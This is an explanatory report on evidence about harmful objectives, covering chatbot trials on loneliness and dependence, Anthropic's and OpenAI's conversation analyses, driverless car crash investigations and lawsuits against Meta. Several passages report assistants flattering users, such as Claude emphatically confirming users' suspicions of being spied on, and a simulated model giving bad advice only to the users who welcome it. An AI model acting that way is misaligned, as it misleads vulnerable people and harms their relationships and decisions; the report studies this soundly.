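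By the end of the study, participants on average felt slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change. People who discussed personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their topics freely. People who chatted for longer each day finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the researchers did not assign how long anyone chatted.

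Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with a voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes of typing. If longer use does harm, comparing people with equal use leaves out the harm that the voice causes by keeping them talking. A company deciding whether to launch a voice version would need to know its total effect, including the effect of longer use.

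In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions of varying friendliness, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

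After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the friendlier versions. People did not find those versions more helpful, and friendliness had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

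Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations about personal problems left people with slightly worse emotional health than a month of conversations about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The conversations about personal problems may not have done harm, because compared with people who had talked to the model only once, those who discussed politics improved and those who discussed their problems stayed the same. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

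Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the assistant rose or fell, and whether they came to mind parting from it more or less. About 23% liked it less but minded parting more, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the difference between versions of the assistant is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern.

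Engagement and attachment were both highest when the model was moderately friendly, and fell when it became too effusive. A company that adjusted friendliness to maximise engagement would therefore end up close to the level that produces the most attachment, even if it never intended to make people attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway from their model's default to that level.

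### Two weeks without an assistant

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They paid the participants to avoid AI for either two weeks or one day and blocked more than thirty AI services in their browsers. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

The people who gave up the assistant for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Their mood, broader well-being and working hours did not change. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

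Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants replace small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of their written answers mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

All of these outcomes except AI use were self-reported, and participants knew they were giving something up, which may have influenced their answers. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who dropped out may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The trial also compares having an assistant with having none. A candid assistant that knew a good recipe would replace the same phone call, so the result is weak evidence about whether sycophancy or engagement targets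 are to blame.

### Companion apps

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer companions rather than general assistants, and research has found both comfort and dependence among their users. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews studies in which many Replika users described the bot as a friend and a source of support. One study identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. In another, people felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

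*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 183 people were asked either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. On average, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

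*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but the researchers did not assign users to keep or drop their companions. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

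### What companies find in their records

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions.

| What the classifiers flagged | Approximate frequency |
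|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |

Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often it emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected, such as that relatives or the government were spying on them. Some users ended relationships or sent accusing messages as a result. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it. Problems of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

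Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whatever the subject. This is the most direct evidence from real users that approval can reward the wrong replies. It does not prove harm, because someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may have good reasons to like the result. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

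OpenAI publishes rates for users instead of conversations, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

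### From a percentage to a number of people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that 0.07% meant 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. The multiplication is right, but the result depends heavily on how often the detection system makes mistakes. When a condition is rare, even a tiny error rate among the many people who don't have it can produce a large share of the cases:

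share flagged = (share affected × detection rate) + (share unaffected × false alarm rate)

OpenAI's post doesn't give either error rate, and it doesn't make clear whether the company has already corrected the 0.07% for errors. In the table, we assume the 0.07% is uncorrected and use invented error rates to show how many of the 800 million users would really be affected.

| Affected users the system detects | Unaffected users it wrongly flags | Users really affected |
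|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 1,120,000 |
| 90% | None | 622,000 |
| 90% | 2 in 10,000 | 445,000 |
| 90% | 5 in 10,000 | 178,000 |

In the last row, the system correctly clears 99.95% of unaffected users, yet most of the people it flags are unaffected. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially for this kind of reason. Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. Its classifiers came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and the classifiers are counted as closely agreeing with a person even when they label a conversation "severe" and the person would call it "moderate".

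Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how much of their distress ChatGPT caused. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, whatever software they use. How the assistant responds to them is a better test of its objective. Clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a safer assistant was feasible, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time and did not follow up with the users.

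### The argument about alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that companies train assistants on the wrong timescale. Ratings and comparisons capture what people like during a conversation. If harms build up over months, for example as someone loses a skill or stops confiding in friends, they won't show up in the ratings, and training will favour replies that cause them. The team, most of whom work at Google, call this "alignment myopia" and want developers to train for long-term well-being instead.

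The claim that immediate approval is a poor guide has good support. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, and Claude's users gave more thumbs-up to conversations that risked misleading them. Kirk and colleagues tested timing directly and found that first impressions exaggerated how much people would like a friendly assistant later. But people still found the friendlier versions slightly more engaging after a month. A company that waited four weeks before asking for ratings would probably still have chosen a friendlier version, and would have missed the growing attachment unless it also measured something other than approval.

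The claim about skills has less evidence behind it. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined as they used AI. This harm is serious, but it may have nothing to do with training on approval. Doctors could lose practice by relying on any accurate tool, even one that never flattered them. Denton and colleagues accept that current training is not the only cause of the risks they describe, but they don't separate the harm caused by a poor objective from the harm caused by having a capable assistant at all.

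The claims about society are mostly conjecture. Denton and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers may contribute less to shared knowledge, that asking chatbots about past events may change how communities remember them, and that private comfort from an AI may weaken public grief and solidarity. For the first two claims, they cite researchers who are also speculating. None of the trials measured these effects, and a trial that gives assistants to scattered individuals couldn't detect a change in a whole community.

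### Does heavy use cause distress, or result from it?

Many people say that assistants help them, and Denton and colleagues list real benefits, including relief from anxiety, practice for difficult conversations and company for people who have little of it. Someone with no one to talk to at three in the morning may be better off with a sycophantic assistant than with none, but will still appear in the statistics as a lonely heavy user.

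Distress often seems to come before chatbot use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a study in which 90% of students who used a chatbot were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, said while sharing personal difficulties with an AI that it was sad to be doing so "because it feels like I have no one else". Others came to depend on a chatbot after telling it their problems and receiving support, so distress may lead to use, which may then lead to dependence.

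Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for later events that increase both ChatGPT use and loneliness, such as a partner leaving in the second week. Zhao and colleagues' trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gave up AI, and it suggests that use does cause some of the loneliness. But people who had been using ChatGPT for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping, so the trial doesn't support the idea that each extra hour does more damage.

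Averages may also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues' simulations produced a model that gave bad advice only to the 2% of users who would welcome it. If a real assistant did the same and lowered those users' emotional health by one standard deviation without affecting anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' trial, one of the largest so far, could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.05 standard deviations.

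## Crash investigations and recalls of driverless cars

A driverless fleet may injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still be worse at one thing, such as stopping for school buses, so a low average can hide harm to a few people. The fleet's crash rate also doesn't explain why a particular car kept moving when it should have stopped. Someone has to examine the car's records to find that out.

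In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. In a driverless taxi recall, the company usually sends new software to cars it already owns, so the cars can stay in service.

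Investigators can use a car's logs to establish when its sensors detected a person, how the software classified that person and which design rule kept the car from braking. They can't tell from one crash how often the same thing will happen or how human drivers would have done over the same distance, so they need statistics to answer those questions.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

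| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
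| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Uber's engineers had not adequately designed the software for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a person's path from their movements only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

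Those were failures of perception and prediction, but in the last 1.2 seconds the software correctly registered a collision course, and Uber's design choices kept the car from braking hard. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they added a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether within Uber's limits, and not just to soften the impact.

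Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. A car at a steady speed therefore needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. The estimates below use simple mechanics and ignore the time brakes take to respond.

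| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both limits | 30–35 mph |
| Brake at once at 7 m/s², with no limit on build-up | 18 mph |
| Brake at once as hard as the car and road allowed | Stops just short |

On these figures, removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. The limit on how abruptly the car could brake mattered more. That limit makes the ride smoother, but it put Herzberg in more danger. It also gives following drivers more time to react, and Uber had some reason to want that, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars, another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber. But if a driving system can't distinguish a false alarm from a real pedestrian, limiting how hard it brakes for false alarms also limits how hard it brakes for pedestrians.

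Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, for technical reasons rather than comfort. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. Uber told the NTSB that its own revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Both companies had an interest in the results, but their estimates suggest that a safer design was feasible.

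The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had relied on an attentive operator to respond in emergencies, then cut the number of people in each car from two to one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and that its stated norms included "a bias for action". After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the impact.

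### Tesla's rolling stops

In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a setting it had deliberately designed to let them roll through some stop signs without stopping. These cars were not driverless, since their owners had to supervise the software. The setting worked only below 5.6 mph, at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the setting with a software update and told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes resulting from it.

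Many human drivers also roll through stops, but a full stop is most useful when the driver has missed someone. The setting removed that protection on the assumption that the software had detected everyone nearby. If it had, rolling through would rarely have hurt anybody.

### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. The company explained in its recall report that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and that it was meant to move the car out of traffic after a collision of that kind.

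Pulling over is a good rule after a scraped door, because a stationary car blocks the road and other vehicles may hit it. In this crash, the software's wrong classification made the car pull over, which was dangerous if anyone was under it. Cruise could have required the software to confirm that nobody was under the car before moving, and its update made cars stay where they were after such a crash. The car's perception failed, but the engineers had also decided how certain it needed to be before it moved.

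Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore drive for years with this fault and still have an excellent safety record. The dragging would not have changed a count of injury crashes, since the woman was already injured.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

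Waymo explained the fault in December 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that the software no longer ranked clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus.

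The cars in these incidents had generally detected the bus and begun to respond properly, but the planner then put the goal of not blocking priority vehicles first. This is probably the clearest public record of a fault in the objective of a commercial driverless fleet. That order of priorities had caused no such trouble until engineers changed the prediction software in August, and going back to the old software might also have stopped the behaviour.

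The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 by the time it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. According to the district's letter, quoted in School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software, but that can't explain the later violations. The count had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and 23 later that month, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370 reported another violation on 25 March.

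In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because police don't cite every violation and schools close for much of the summer.

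### A wrong answer from Michigan

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

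The assistant made the mistake, but the software was uncertain enough to ask, and Waymo's engineers had decided that one answer was enough for the car to go. How sure a car must be before it moves is part of its objective. Under a simple cost function, it should move only if:

chance the bus is loading × cost of passing it < chance it isn't × cost of waiting for nothing

Suppose the software estimates a 1% chance that the bus is loading. If the engineers treated passing a loading bus as 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car will stay, because it goes only when the chance is below about 0.1%. If they treated it as 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2% and the car will go. The sensors and the uncertainty are the same in both cases, but an investigator who looked only at the classification would blame perception. The indifference points in published reward functions depend on the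 same kind of trade-off.

Investigators with access to the company's simulator could replay the scene and change one part at a time. If the car stays put once the software has the right classification, perception was at fault, but if it still drives off, the planner's priorities or rules were. They could also replay the January scene with a correct answer from Michigan, or with a rule that requires two people to agree. Outsiders have to rely on recall notices, which often describe what the car did without explaining why. According to NHTSA, one Waymo recall in 2026 concerned cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. The cars had presumably detected something, but the notice doesn't explain why they kept going.

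The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin cases. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. The evidence so far points to a fault in the objective during the autumn of 2025 and a human error in one case in January. Most of the violations after the fix have no public explanation.

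### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in response to the NTSB's inquiry that no collision had occurred and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The comparison with human drivers may well be true. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report includes no figures.

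The evidence on crashes in general is much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the comparison there covered only about 555,000 Waymo miles, as Collision Repair Mag notes. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or fewer would change the result substantially.

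According to Waymo, its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. The company's more recent figures are similar for both groups and show 82% fewer injury crashes overall, almost the same as the independent estimate.

That figure depends on some choices that favour Waymo. The company raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. In its data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injured somebody. The table recalculates Waymo's figures under harsher assumptions.

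| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | −74% |
| Half of Waymo's miles left out as empty | 1.34 | 3.77 | −64% |
| Both changes | 1.34 | 2.56 | −48% |

The last row is too harsh on Waymo, since people do fail to report crashes, and even there Waymo's crash rate is about half the human rate. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo would compare with a sober and attentive driver. It also excludes freeways and other companies, most of which don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate a rate.

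Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers use. Jang had an AI model read these descriptions and judge which vehicle had struck the other. The points of contact recorded on the form showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang therefore used the contact points to compare who hit whom.

### Safer on average, worse for some

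Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers in a city would injure 1,000 people over a certain distance, including ten children getting on or off school buses. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet causes 80% fewer of the other 990 injuries, which leaves 198, but injures 20 children getting on or off school buses instead of ten. The city is much safer overall, with total injuries down 78% from 1,000 to 218, even though the danger to these children has doubled.

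Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars do this. Every group of road users that the company reports separately is safer, and the improvement is largest for pedestrians. But the groups are broad, and Waymo recorded only seven crashes with injuries to pedestrians in 271 million miles, too few to study children separately, let alone children near buses. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating, but one collision is little evidence of how often such crashes happen.

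Jang cites a 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, who matched about 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high when turning. A single average would hide these differences. The study mixed many companies and included cars with a human supervisor, so it doesn't describe Waymo's current fleet.

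Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, argues that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video. That is sound advice for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but it is less helpful for finding faults that the company could fix. Cameras on the buses revealed the Austin violations, which crash rates would have missed because none involved a collision.

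Crash reports also leave out disruption that doesn't involve a collision. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in its way. The miles Waymo's cars drive empty lower its injury rate but add to traffic. Reducing this disruption can conflict with safety, because the feature that sent cars past school buses was meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles. If Waymo's engineers weaken it too much, more buses and ambulances may get stuck behind stationary taxis, and the crash rate won't include those delays.

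## Court cases and regulatory action

Lawsuits can reveal documents that a company would never publish. During discovery, a stage before an American civil trial, each side must hand over relevant records and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states that sued Meta in federal court relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained this way.

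A verdict is weaker evidence about a system's objective than the documents presented in the case. A civil jury decides whether particular legal claims are more likely true than not, and those claims may concern warnings or advertising rather than the system's objective. A settlement is even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to end a case it could have won.

### What Meta's documents and witnesses revealed

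The fullest public record comes from New Mexico's 2023 lawsuit against Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Judge Bryan Biedscheid set out the evidence in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). An internal presentation from 2020 had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from June 2023, stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." This is direct evidence of what Meta optimised for in teenagers' feeds at the time, though it doesn't include the weights on those terms.

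Meta also knew that many teenagers struggled to stop using Instagram. In a 2022 presentation that Meta submitted as evidence, its staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. About 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. These figures don't show how much of the problem ranking caused, since notifications and friends' messages also keep people up.

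The clearest example of a misaligned objective involved account recommendations. Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, testified that its ranking had become better at identifying people's interests. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, pointed out that this works equally well for someone whose interest is little girls. In a 2019 test, Meta found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The judge gave no figure for ordinary adults, so we can't tell how much higher the groomers' share was. But the same test found that people who followed minors were recommended similar accounts, as we would expect from a system built to predict interest.

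Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier analysed Twitter's code, testified that Meta could change what it optimises for by asking users more often what they value, giving less weight to impulsive signals, or measuring value over the long run instead of relying on short experiments. His testimony is good evidence that alternatives were technically feasible, but nobody has shown how much better off teenagers would be with them.

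Lawyers and leakers both select the documents that help their case, but in court the other side can produce its own documents and cross-examine the witnesses.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., brought the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She blamed features such as automatic scrolling on Instagram and YouTube for an addiction that led to anxiety, depression and a poor body image. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). According to Good Morning America, they awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million.

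The jury found that YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", knew or should have known of a danger to minors, and failed to warn users (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form*, 2026). It also found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming Kaley.

The verdict form had no question about which feature did the harm, or whether a different ranking formula would have prevented it. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had also repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Since a ranking formula works by choosing content, the verdict is better evidence about features such as endless scrolling than about the ranking objective. The verdict also concerns only one person, Kaley. Instagram could have seriously harmed her even if its average effect on teenagers were close to zero.

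On 9 June Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. She found ample evidence for the verdict and for punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Scientific American (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

### New Mexico: a harmful objective left in place

In March 2026, in the first of two stages of New Mexico's case, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and fined it the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. To count the violations, jurors estimated how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The verdict is therefore about what Meta told people, and Meta could have avoided this liability without changing its feed if it had described the feed honestly.

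Biedscheid then ruled, without a jury, on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treated the harm to children as the pollution, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment.

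The judge also found that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement, in ways that harmed teenagers. But he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He thought the state's proposals were too vague to enforce and likely to interfere with Meta's business as much as putting a factory into receivership would. Changing how the platforms display posts would probably also break federal law. The long-term holdout experiments that Moehring and colleagues propose might address the objection about vagueness, because a court could check whether a company had run them and published the results.

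Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop most notifications to teenagers at night and during school, hide like counts by default, and limit teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the heaviest 1% of Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours over 30 days, so the cap would cut their use by at least 38%. It would not reduce the use of a teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the two platforms.

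One part of the order bars Meta's systems from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the minor, however much engagement Meta predicts. The company can still maximise engagement among the remaining matches. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS News.

### The Meta settlement

A federal trial of similar claims by four states began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

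Meta admits no wrongdoing in the agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that the agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states and territories, and that individuals and schools can still sue. The agreement also ended a trial that Bansal and Hendrix say was due to run through October, so the public will not hear the remaining testimony.

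The table gives the main terms for users under 18, based on Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Term | On by default? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Yes | Caps exposure |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | Caps exposure |
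| Most notifications off at night and during school | Yes | Removes prompts to return |
| Like counts hidden | Yes | Removes a reward, but ranking can still use likes |
| Autoplay off | No | Makes continued viewing more deliberate |
| Non-personalised feed | No | Replaces the ranking objective |

Only the last term, the alternative feed, changes the objective, and only for teenagers who choose it or whose parents require it. Few may use it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, internal Meta data showed that fewer than 2% of users adopted some safety tools and fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Meta has agreed to remind teenagers about this feed, which may lead more of them to switch, but if only 2% did, the rest would still have a feed ranked by Meta's usual formula. Those who switched might not benefit much either, since adults whom researchers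 moved to a chronological feed on X were no happier for it.

A time limit can still do good. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram but values only the first 90 minutes. A two-hour limit saves her an hour she didn't want to spend. During the remaining half-hour of unwanted viewing, the feed still picks posts to hold her attention. The limit may also weaken Meta's incentive slightly, because once she regularly reaches two hours, more compelling posts can't keep her any longer. The limit doesn't change Meta's incentive for a boy who spends 40 minutes a day.

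Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would get around the controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But she declined to prolong the case "for a tweak", the Daily Journal reports. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would apparently stay confidential.

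### Tighter limits if rivals agree

If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent rules, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta will also owe the states about $5 billion more, provided the rivals take on comparable payments. The rivals can become bound through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance.

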